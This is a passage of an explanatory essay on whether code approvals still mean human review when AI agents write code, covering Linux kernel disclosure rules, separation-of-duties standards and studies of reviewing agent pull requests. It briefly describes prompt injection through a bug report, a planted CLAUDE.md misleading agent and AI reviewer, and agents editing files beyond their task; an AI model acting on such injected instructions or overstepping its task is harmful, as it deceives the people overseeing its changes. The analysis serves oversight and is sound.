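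The duty to understand the code is in a separate document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. The guidelines apply when a tool, rather than one of the people who signed off, produced a meaningful amount of the contribution. That includes a function written by a chatbot or a file that an assistant generated and a person tidied up, but not spelling corrections, code completion or automatic reformatting. Submitters must understand everything they submit and be ready to answer review comments, and they shouldn't send a contribution unless they can defend all of it. This requirement to understand the code is explicit, whereas a Reviewed-by tag only implies that the reviewer understood it.

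Under the guidelines, submitters should also be open about how they made the change. They can name the tools, mark the parts the tools affected, describe the testing, and include the prompts or, after a long session, a summary of them. If the payment company had followed this advice, the colleague reviewing the retry change could have read the engineer's prompt, which isn't in the diff, and noticed that it didn't mention double charges.

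Agents that look for bugs are also instructed to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it, and state plainly what they couldn't build or check. They must never send anything themselves. GitHub's agent, by contrast, can open its own pull request.

An approver can check only some of the submitter's duties.

| The submitter must | How an approver could check |
|---|---|
| Review all the AI-generated code | Only indirectly, from the submitter's answers to questions |
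| Understand the whole submission | By asking questions, though the submitter may pass them on to the agent |
| Comply with the licensing rules | Hardly at all, unless the approver happens to recognise copied code |
| Add their own sign-off | By looking at the commit message |
| Describe the tools, prompts and testing | By reading the description, which may leave things out |
| Take full responsibility | Only later, when something breaks |

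In 2025, kernel developer David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their code and would simply put his questions to the tool that wrote it. Licensing is difficult for both sides, and Corbet pointed out that submitters are unlikely to be better placed than maintainers to judge the copyright status of AI-generated code. Someone who submits an agent's code doesn't know its origin as they would if they had written it, so they are mostly reporting that they know of no problem.

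### The rise of Assisted-by

Sasha Levin, who maintains older Linux kernel releases, gave a talk in June 2025 about using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind coding agents, to generate a kernel patch. This surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. The kernel's rules had not required Levin to mention the model.

Developers then proposed several ways to disclose tool use. One wanted a Generated-by tag for all code-writing tools, AI or otherwise. Levin preferred to reuse Co-developed-by, a tag for human co-authors, while Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a new tag, Assisted-by. Some developers wanted a permanent record that they could search later. Kees Cook thought developers might one day need to find every patch a particular tool had produced. Rostedt hoped to spot patterns in a tool's bugs, and Laurent Pinchart expected a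 tag to help with copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information didn't belong in the permanent history because it mattered only during review.

Kernel developers discussed this question in December 2025 at the Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting of about thirty people. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their use of tools. Levin promised to write this down but didn't commit to enforcing it. He then drafted the document on AI assistants, and Corbet applied it after giving others a chance to object. The document came out with version 7.0 of the kernel.

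The original tag named both the tool and the model, followed by any specialised analysis programs:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Few contributors seem to have noticed the rule at first. Corbet proposed adding it to *Submitting patches*, with a warning that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

### The fall of Assisted-by

In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`. He argued in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o's reason for dropping the name was more practical, since some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public.

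Corbet hesitated to apply the patch without a consensus because he didn't think setting policy was his role. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags from patches before accepting them, which undermined the rule regardless of what the tag contained. The project did adopt the shorter form, and a later version of the document gives `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` as its example.

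Jeff Layton went further in the thread *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), where he argued for dropping the requirement because not everyone followed it and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the project should get people to comply. He didn't care which model a submitter named, and would have accepted an invented name, but he wanted the "signal" that an LLM had been involved so that he could review the patch accordingly.

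By October he had changed his mind. The Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed on 8 October to retire the tag, and the next day Levin sent the mailing list a patch removing the requirement from the documentation. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives the figures behind the decision, from the news site LWN. Of 18,533 non-merge changes during the development of version 7.3, only 1,884 (about 10%) carried the tag. LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted changes was surely much higher. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

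News reports disagreed about whether the matter was settled. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), dated 16 October, treats Levin's patch as a well-supported proposal that nobody had yet merged. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), published a day later, presents the decision as final. The published documentation now settles the question, since *AI Coding Assistants* no longer has a section on attribution and its bug-fixing instructions no longer mention Assisted-by.

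But Slashdot's headline overstates what the project dropped. Kernel contributors can now leave out a tag, but the project still expects them to disclose substantial AI use. As a developer pointed out during the July debate, the guidelines on tool-generated content still call for submitters to be transparent about where their code came from. Attendees at the summit also agreed that maintainers still want to know how a submitter made a patch, and suggested putting this in the cover letter, the introductory email sent with a set of patches.

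### What can an approver no longer see?

An approver who reads the cover letter may lose very little if AI use is disclosed there instead of in a tag. One developer used the disclosure to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, and didn't need a tag as long as the submission disclosed AI use in some readable form. A cover letter can also explain what the AI did, which `Assisted-by: LLM` could not. The tag's advantage was that maintainers could see it at once and search for it.

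The tag also did not show whether the submitter understood the code, which is what matters most to an approver. One participant in the July debate asked how much help called for a tag, and contrasted a patch generated from a single prompt with one that the submitter had carefully reviewed. Both would have carried the same tag. Another suggestion was to add a note after the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". The second note would be useful to approvers, but few submitters would write it.

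The tag became part of the permanent history when a change was merged, but the cover letter normally stays in the mailing-list archive. So a developer who traces a bug to a particular change can no longer expect the commit message to show that an LLM helped write it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, predicts that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them.

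That objection would be stronger if submitters had used the tag consistently. Suppose that half of the 18,533 changes in version 7.3 involved AI, and that every tag was accurate. About 7,400 AI-assisted changes would then have had no tag, or 44% of all untagged changes. A tag on a faulty change would have been informative, but the lack of one would have been close to useless. Cook had hoped people could search for all the patches a tool had produced, but that search would have missed four out of five, even when the tag still named the tool.

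### Could anyone have enforced the tag?

Vlastimil Babka argued in July that nobody could enforce a requirement to disclose LLM use. A maintainer may see many signs that an LLM wrote a patch, but if the submitter denies it, the maintainer has no definite proof. Babka believed that this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management code. If maintainers treat tagged patches with more suspicion, they penalise the submitters who were honest, and others learn not to disclose. He preferred to let maintainers give low priority to anything they took for careless AI output, tagged or not. Torvalds had said in January that the people who send such patches don't label them.

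Kroah-Hartman answered in July that he could ask submitters he suspected, and if they lied, "that's on them". A rule against concealment at least makes silence a violation, and it gives a maintainer who later discovers the truth a reason to distrust that contributor. In October Pinchart argued similarly that the project still needed a way to set expectations, even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds replied by sarcastically comparing AI to compilers, and said he expected contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

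Babka is right about proof, but the kernel has other rules that nobody can strictly enforce. A maintainer can't prove that a submitter read every line of an agent's code either. The duty to understand the code is easier to test, because a submitter who can't explain why it takes a lock where it does probably doesn't understand it, though some submitters will get their answers from the agent. Questions like this don't reveal whether an LLM was involved, since a good programmer might be able to answer all of them about code that an agent wrote.

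The 10% figure is weaker evidence against enforcement than it looks, because few maintainers were asking submitters about AI use and at least one was deleting the tags. The project had tried a written rule with a mild warning, and that failed. Corbet told the October summit that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it, and the summit chose to drop it, which was easier. Shuah Khan, another maintainer, still found the tag useful.

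### AI policies in other projects

Many projects have no written rule on AI use to enforce. Hora and Robbes looked for AI policies in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found them in 118, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement, so about 60 of the 1,000 projects had a disclosure rule. In most of the others, an approver can't conclude anything from a pull request's failure to mention AI.

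Hora and colleagues later examined 281 policies and found a similar pattern. Most projects allowed some use of AI, often on the condition that a person was involved, was accountable and disclosed the AI use. Involvement is a loose requirement, since a person could meet it by writing half the code or perhaps by reading the result once.

Written policies may nevertheless change what submitters do. A study by Chen and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also summarise, found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that write them may already have had more conscientious contributors. Even so, the finding suggests that submitters don't always ignore disclosure rules.

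Policies on AI help differ widely between projects such as Kubernetes and NetBSD, an operating system. According to an LWN passage that Pinchart quoted to his Linux kernel colleagues, Kubernetes requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line. Reviewers therefore learn about the AI help, but the code's permanent history doesn't record it. Linux kernel developers arrived at nearly the same arrangement three months later.

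NetBSD's guidelines classify LLM-generated code as "tainted", meaning of doubtful origin. According to the news site It's FOSS, nobody may add such code without written approval from the project's core developers. An approver at NetBSD can in theory assume that a person wrote any change that arrives without this permission. But contributors who expect a refusal have a strong reason not to disclose using an LLM. The same is true at Gentoo, a Linux distribution that banned AI-generated contributions outright in 2024. Mark Brown told kernel developers in 2025 that people would use the tools silently whatever the project decided, and that it was better to encourage them to be open.

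### Does any duty fall on the approver?

The kernel's AI rules let maintainers choose how to handle AI-assisted patches. A maintainer might treat one like any other patch, reject it outright, ask for extra testing, or give it lower priority than work written by people. They might also suggest a better prompt or ask the submitter to explain the code in more detail. If the submitter can't defend the patch, the maintainer may reject it without a detailed review. Submitters of automatically generated contributions should "expect additional scrutiny", but the guidelines don't require any particular person to provide it.

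Maintainers seem to have wanted it that way. Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, said in July that he had ignored patches he took for careless AI output and that others had then second-guessed him "enormously". He wanted it made completely clear that maintainers were allowed to ignore such patches. A duty to examine every AI-assisted patch would have made his problem worse, since an agent can produce patches faster than he can read them.

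Separate rules set the approver's duties. A kernel developer who offers a Reviewed-by must have carried out a technical review, no matter who or what wrote the code. NetBSD comes closest to giving approvers a duty specific to AI, because its core developers must decide in writing whether AI-generated code may enter the codebase. They could decide on legal grounds without judging whether the code works.

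Approvers can refuse to start a review until the submitter has met their conditions. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with experience of code review. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterwards. Without these, they were more likely to postpone or reject the change. These answers are what reviewers say they would do, and they may be less strict when they have a deadline.

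An approver who does go ahead may be relying on a review that the submitter never did. Suppose the engineer skimmed the agent's 600 lines and sent the retry change to the kernel, and a maintainer gave it an Acked-by after a quick look, trusting that the engineer had read every line. Nobody would have read the line that creates the payment identifier, and only the engineer would have broken the kernel's AI rules.

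## Does an approval still mean that two people were involved?

The engineer and the maintainer in that example each relied on the other, and nobody read the crucial line. But two people handled the change, and either could have stopped it. An approval used to show at least that much, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests and Google requires an LGTM from someone other than the author. Two names on a change therefore meant two people, but now one of the names may belong to an agent.

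### Why standards ask for a second person

The underlying principle, which auditors call separation of duties, is that no single person should control a sensitive process from start to finish. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies the principle to businesses that handle card data. Its reasons are that oversight catches errors and that fraud becomes harder because "two people would need to collude" to hide it.

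The second person has to meet different requirements for each of these reasons. A reviewer has to know the subject and look carefully to catch errors, but to deter fraud they mainly have to be someone the author doesn't control. Suppose a dishonest engineer at the payment company wants to send refunds to their own card. If a colleague must approve the code, the engineer has to disguise it or persuade the colleague to join in. Even a colleague who reads quickly is some deterrent, because the engineer can't know in advance which lines the colleague will look at. Requiring a colleague's approval also hinders an attacker who has stolen one developer's password.

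### What the standards require

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard that grades how well organisations protect their software from tampering. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of requirements, and only the highest requires two-party review. At that level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, including any edits made during review.

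SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so neither a coding agent nor an AI reviewer can be one of the two people. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that copies code between repositories or updates outside libraries. The robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A coding agent fits this exemption poorly because even a developer who can't alter the agent's program can prompt it to write almost anything.

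PCI DSS requires a manual or automated review of custom software before release, or both. If a person reviews the code, it must be someone other than the "originating code author", and management must also approve the change. The person who approves for management can't be the author or the reviewer, so a manually reviewed change involves three people.

Those conditions apply only to manual reviews. A company that switches entirely to automated review no longer needs a separate reviewer or management approval. It still has to separate development roles from production roles, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. If the staff is small and one person has several roles, other procedural controls may replace that separation.

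When an agent wrote the code, the "originating code author" could be either the agent or the developer who prompted it. If it is the agent, the developer may act as the reviewer, and the manager who approves the change is the second person. If it is the developer, a colleague must also review the change. Either way, management approval keeps at least two people involved. The wording may change because, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, the council asked for comments on the standard in June 2026.

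The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, because such systems can't take on responsibility, but says they may contribute to a person's decision. It also advises companies to keep a human involved in creating and deploying software. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends a human owner and explicit developer approval for every AI-generated change, and rejects AI approval as a substitute for human review.

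One developer could follow all of this advice by owning the agent's change, reading it and approving it. The newer guidance on AI is mainly meant to ensure that some human is responsible, whereas separation of duties requires two people. A company that follows only that guidance may therefore drop the second person without noticing.

European financial rules are clearer about who can approve a change. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which covers how financial firms manage their technology risks, requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them (text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management*). A developer who prompts an agent has requested the change, even if they wrote none of the code.

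### Two accounts, one person

An approval can involve only one person. In the simplest case, a developer gives an agent a task, the agent opens a pull request under its own account, and the developer approves it. The same developer decided what the change should do and whether to accept it, but a rule against approving one's own pull request doesn't prevent this because the author and the approver have different accounts.

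GitHub doesn't let the person who asks its agent, Copilot, for a pull request supply the required approval. Its current documentation is inconsistent about whether that person can approve the pull request at all. GitHub's instructions on Copilot's output allow the approval but don't count it, while its general instructions rule it out for anyone who assigned the issue to Copilot. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* also rules it out, as did an earlier version of GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*.

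The rule has no effect in a project that requires no approvals, and repository owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved. It also depends on whether GitHub can identify who gave the agent its task. GitHub's *Application card* explains that Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and link to the session log. A company that runs a different agent through its own bot account may itself have to track who requested each task and disregard that person's approval.

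GitHub's option to require that someone else approve the latest edits, which Stacklok's *Branch Protection* also describes, doesn't ensure that two people were involved. If the agent pushed the edits from its own account, the requester counts as someone else, so the requester's approval satisfies the requirement.

Many agents instead work under the developer's account. GitHub then treats the developer as the author and doesn't let them approve the change, just as if they had typed the code themselves. The record hides the agent's part, but a colleague's approval still means that two people were involved. Some projects also regard the developer as the author in principle. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* quotes the policy of Fedora, a Linux distribution, that the contributor "is always the author". A participant in the Python community's discussion *CLA Bot and AI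 Agents?* similarly called an agent a tool rather than an author.

When an agent shares a person's account and also approves changes, an approval under that person's name doesn't prove that the person looked at the change. This was the case with the technical lead's approvals at Bashi AI. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends giving AI systems their own credentials, which companies can track and revoke. Separate credentials would show which approvals came from an agent, but they also create an extra account that a simple approval rule counts as a second person. A team that adopts them therefore also needs a rule that counts people rather than accounts.

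### The retry change under three arrangements

Suppose the payment company requires one approval for the retry change, and leave aside the directory owner. An independent person here is someone who didn't request the change and can refuse it.

| Who submits and who approves | Accounts | People | Independent people | Does GitHub count the approval? | Does it meet SLSA's two-party rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
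| The agent's account submits; the engineer who prompted it approves | 2 | 1 | 0 | No, if the agent is Copilot | No |
| The agent's account submits; a colleague approves | 2, plus the engineer as co-author if the agent is Copilot | 2 | 1 | Yes | Only if the engineer also agrees to the final version |
| The engineer's account submits; an AI reviewer approves | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes, if an administrator has enabled it | No |

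When the engineer approves the agent's pull request, the only person who judges the result is the one who forgot to mention double charges in the prompt. GitHub would block the merge if the agent were Copilot. If the agent used a bot account and GitHub didn't know who had requested the change, the merge might go through, and an auditor who looked only at the account names could think two people were involved. A PCI DSS assessor is more likely to notice, because the standard's procedure for checking manual reviews includes interviewing staff as well as examining records.

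A colleague's approval brings in an independent person who can ask what happens when the bank's reply goes missing. But that colleague may be the only person who has seen the code, because an engineer can prompt an agent to write a change and never open the diff. Two people would still have taken part, but the engineer would only have described the change.

That is why the table gives a qualified answer for SLSA. The agent uploaded the change and isn't a trusted person, so on a strict reading the engineer who requested the change must also agree to the finished code. The engineer could show this by approving the pull request, where GitHub permits it. GitHub wouldn't count the approval, but it would record that the requester had accepted that version.

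When an AI reviewer approves the engineer's pull request, no second person is involved. Where administrators have enabled Copilot's approvals, GitHub can reject an engineer's approval of an agent's code but accept an AI's approval of the same code, although one person is involved in both cases. Accepting the AI's approval is hard to reconcile with GitHub's advice to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them.

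The AI reviewer may not be independent of the engineer or the agent either. According to GitHub, the review instructions that Copilot takes from the branch under review can include a file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code takes instructions from the same file. If that file wrongly states that the bank recognises every repeated charge, the agent may write the retry code, and Copilot may review it, on that assumption. An engineer could also put the false statement there deliberately. Another person who read the diff might question the statement, but under this arrangement nobody else has to read the diff.

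### Is the requester a second reader?

The engineer may deserve some credit for reviewing code that an agent wrote. Authors overlook their own mistakes partly because they know what they meant to write. The engineer reads the agent's code almost as a stranger would and can compare it with what they wanted. If the purpose of review is to have someone other than the author read the code, the engineer's review meets it.

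The engineer can also protect the company from the agent. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends that companies treat an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats. OWASP describes an attack that could make an agent act this way, in which an attacker hides instructions in a bug report and the agent follows them when a developer asks it to fix the bug. An engineer who reads the diff may notice the resulting change. Requiring the engineer's approval stops the agent from changing production code on its own, and in that sense it does separate duties.

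A dishonest engineer can tell an agent to add a backdoor to the payment system and then approve the code. The agent might refuse, but the engineer could write those lines personally or describe them as something harmless. Separation of duties is partly meant to prevent this, so the person who requested the code can't count as the second person for that purpose, however carefully they read it.

Whether the engineer catches an honest mistake depends on where it came from. If the engineer's prompt specified one identifier per payment and the agent created one per attempt, the engineer has a fair chance of noticing. If the engineer didn't know that a bank can take money and fail to report it, they will leave this out of the prompt and won't look for it in the code.

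Suppose half of the company's engineers know about this behaviour, and anyone who knows will spot the double charge. An engineer who reviews the agent's work alone will miss it half the time. If a colleague chosen at random also reviews the work, both will miss it only about a quarter of the time. The colleague helps less if everyone on the team learned how the bank works from the same faulty document.

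Requesters may also read too narrowly. OWASP warns that agents routinely edit files outside their task and that reviewers miss these edits because they concentrate on the requested change. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no figures. Requesters are probably the most prone to it, and they may also be short of time. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* points out that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. If each produced a change as large as the retry code, the developer would have 7,200 lines to read.

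The more closely the requester directs the agent, the less they come to its code as an outsider. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) tells requesters that others may comment on Copilot's pull request but "you get the final say" on what it implements. After several rounds of corrections, the requester will have made many of the design decisions an author would normally make.

A team should therefore expect the requester to read the agent's code, but should count that reading as the author's own check and ask someone else for the approval. A developer who works alone has no one else to ask. The small-team allowance in PCI DSS offers a partial remedy. Its example is a developer who is also an administrator and uses a separate account, with different permissions, for each role. This limits what each account can do, but both still belong to one person.

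## Does an approval show that a person read the change?

Suppose the payment company does ask a second engineer to approve the retry change, and this colleague uses their own account. GitHub's record of the approval doesn't show how much of the change the colleague read. Anyone who wants to know has to infer it from the approval click, the comments and the time that passed.

### Clicks, comments and elapsed time

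Clicking Approve shows only that a person or an agent using the account agreed to the merge. GitHub's "Viewed" boxes add little evidence, because a reviewer can tick one without reading the file.

Comments are better evidence that someone read the change. If the colleague asks why line 412 creates a new identifier for each attempt, they have almost certainly read that line, unless a review agent drafted the question for them. But the question doesn't show whether they read the rest of the change. A careful reader may also find nothing to comment on, so an approval without comments could follow a thorough reading or no reading.

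Elapsed time can sometimes rule out reading but can't establish it. If the colleague approves 600 lines forty seconds after first seeing them, they haven't read the code. If they approve the next morning, they may have spent two hours on it or two minutes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, over about seven months of 2025. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments over that period, so Yu and colleagues think the changes spent most of the extra hours waiting in a queue.

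### How often do people visibly take part?

The most direct study of human participation is *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). It covers 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, taken from the public dataset AIDev and limited to projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that did, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both took part in 4,034. (The paper's text gives the last group as 40.34% of reviewed pull requests, but its counts make it 31%.) Overall, a person visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of the pull requests.

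When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written changes within the same projects, the difference in participation almost disappeared. This suggests that people don't neglect agents' code in particular. The table shows their results, recalculated as shares of all pull requests.

| | Agent-written, all popular projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
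|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only agents reviewed | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people reviewed | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and agents reviewed | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Direct review comments by people, per 100 pull requests | 21 | 43 | 74 |

In the shared projects, a person took part in 30.1% of agent-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones, so the 84% figure depends a good deal on which projects are in the sample. But about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes in these projects were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone can give an instruction like that after seeing a failed test, without opening the diff.

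Even the comments that Duma and colleagues class as direct human review include "lgtm", "thanks" and reminders to merge. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism but couldn't do so consistently. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

The study is also limited because it counts every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read all of it and silently approved. Duma and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no way to tell the cases apart. Their results therefore describe visible participation, and someone may have read some of the 61% attentively.

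### Changes that nobody commented on

Other studies have also found that changes often get no review comments. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found none on 90.6% of agent-written pull requests, and none on 98.2% of those written by OpenAI's Codex. Among accepted changes, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819.

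Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, investigated why projects accept or reject changes that nobody discusses. Of 7,191 agent-written pull requests to popular Python projects, 69.8% had no comments or discussion. Codex had written nearly all of the undiscussed pull requests that were already closed, and projects had merged 95.7% of Codex's. Hasan and colleagues used three analysis tools to measure complexity, other quality problems and security weaknesses in each project before and after each change. None of these measures explained the decisions.

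Reviewers may still have read the code. A reviewer may reject a tidy change because the project doesn't need it, which the tools can't detect. Also, among Codex's silent changes, 46.6% of the rejected ones increased the number of quality problems, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. Hasan and colleagues consider this pattern too weak to explain the decisions, but it is roughly what we would expect if people, or at least automated checks, had caught some of the worse changes.

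Reviewers often seem to approve changes without commenting on specific lines. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined merged changes in the public codebases of AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects, excluding 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. Only 20–26% of the changes had a human comment on a particular line, so most of the formal reviews left no sign of which lines the reviewer had looked at.

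The accounts that submitted in bulk had much less review. By mid-2026, people had reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from these accounts. Bodkin and colleagues included any account with 300 or more merged pull requests in a quarter, so some may have been running older kinds of automation.

### When people do comment

Some evidence suggests instead that people work harder when reviewing agents' code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects (*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, 2026). When people started the review, conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code.

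The 11.8% increase adds only about one comment for every five conversations, because conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments. Only 6,519 of the conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code, and much of the extra length came from exchanges with the agent. In one conversation of 16 turns, the reviewer was certainly paying attention, but mostly to what the agent said it would do. The reviewer asked the agent to move some edits into a separate pull request, and the agent agreed, then explained that it couldn't create pull requests.

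People were also less likely to ask questions about agents' code. Zhong and colleagues classed 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code as attempts to understand it, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers may have found the agents' code clearer, or may have doubted that anyone could tell them why it was written that way. The study covers only code that somebody commented on, so it can't show how often people read the rest.

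Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests by theme. The model's labels matched a human's about 79% of the time.

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Functionality and logic | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundant code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
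| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing edits | 10% |
| Security | 2.9% |

A comment about logic is fairly good evidence that the reviewer followed the code, while a reviewer can spot a formatting problem at a glance. If people wrote these comments, they were often reading closely. But Haider and Zimmermann don't report removing comments by AI reviewers, and there were probably many. Duma and colleagues, using the same dataset, attributed 72% of review comments to agents. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* started with 9,403 comments on accepted changes and had 2,735 left after cleaning the data and excluding bots. The 3,177 pull requests are also less than a tenth of the 33,596 in the dataset's popular projects. Close reading occurs, but these comments aren't enough to show that it is usual.

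### Are people reading more or less?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines the histories of 2,860 GitHub projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes. Projects also seem to have chosen which changes to check, as they merged 69% of agents' test changes without human review but only 25% of their bug fixes.

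Yu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Their 400 reviewers approved 27.9% of agent-written changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who have approved many agent-written changes without trouble inspect the next one less out of habit.

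Yu and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. That would also happen if the agents had improved, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. All four of the main agents in the study were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. A follow-up on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for an early warning in the wording of reviews. Approval rates shifted before the wording did, so a manager who waits for comments to sound perfunctory may notice the problem late.

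The two trends can both be real. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether any person reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how much repeat reviewers wrote when they did. More changes may now get a review, and each review may be thinner. The figures from Bodkin and colleagues fit this reading. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of ordinary changes with a human review held steady at about 80%, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. (Part of that fall may only mean that the code had become wordier.)

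Studies also conflict because researchers define a reviewer differently. In the average project that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the person who had invoked the agent was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agent-written changes, and someone else joined in for another 25.4%. If the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reader, agent-written changes had one more often than human-written changes did (65.5% compared with 48%), but if that person counts as the author, as the rules on self-approval usually require, they had one less often (25.4%).

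*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI's measurements of 22,000 developers, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani, a software engineer, points out that Faros sells products in this market. The 31.3% is a relative increase, so without the starting level we can't tell whether unreviewed merges became common.

### How faster writing could lead to thinner reading

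Agarwal and colleagues doubted that more counting would settle these conflicts, so they gathered practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. They used language models to label a sample of 3,100, then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described.

In the usual account, agents let each developer submit more code, but the number of reviewers and their working hours stay the same. Each reviewer has more lines to get through and most often copes by looking less closely. One practitioner wrote that an engineer facing 200 AI-generated pull requests in a few weeks is "skimming, not reading".

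A team can move hours from writing code to reviewing it, but many developers like reviewing less and tire of it, and a tired reviewer checks less carefully even when there is time. Reviewers may also read less carefully when a change looks professional, and agents tend to write neat, conventional code. But a reviewer who wants to know why the code works as it does has to reconstruct the reasons, so careful reading takes longer per line, and there are also more lines to read.

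Some reviewers are suspicious of agents' code and read it more slowly. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% of practitioners said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. A team can also decide which changes need a person's full attention and leave the rest to automated checks.

Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory for others to test. People who write about code review online are often early adopters or have something to sell, and a language model may have written some of the posts. But the theory's first step is well supported. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, and no one has suggested that people's reading speed has kept pace.

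### How long would it take to read everything?

A study of code review at Cisco, the networking company, measured how quickly reviewers worked and how many defects they found. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less, and their effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Conley, reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, and 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average.

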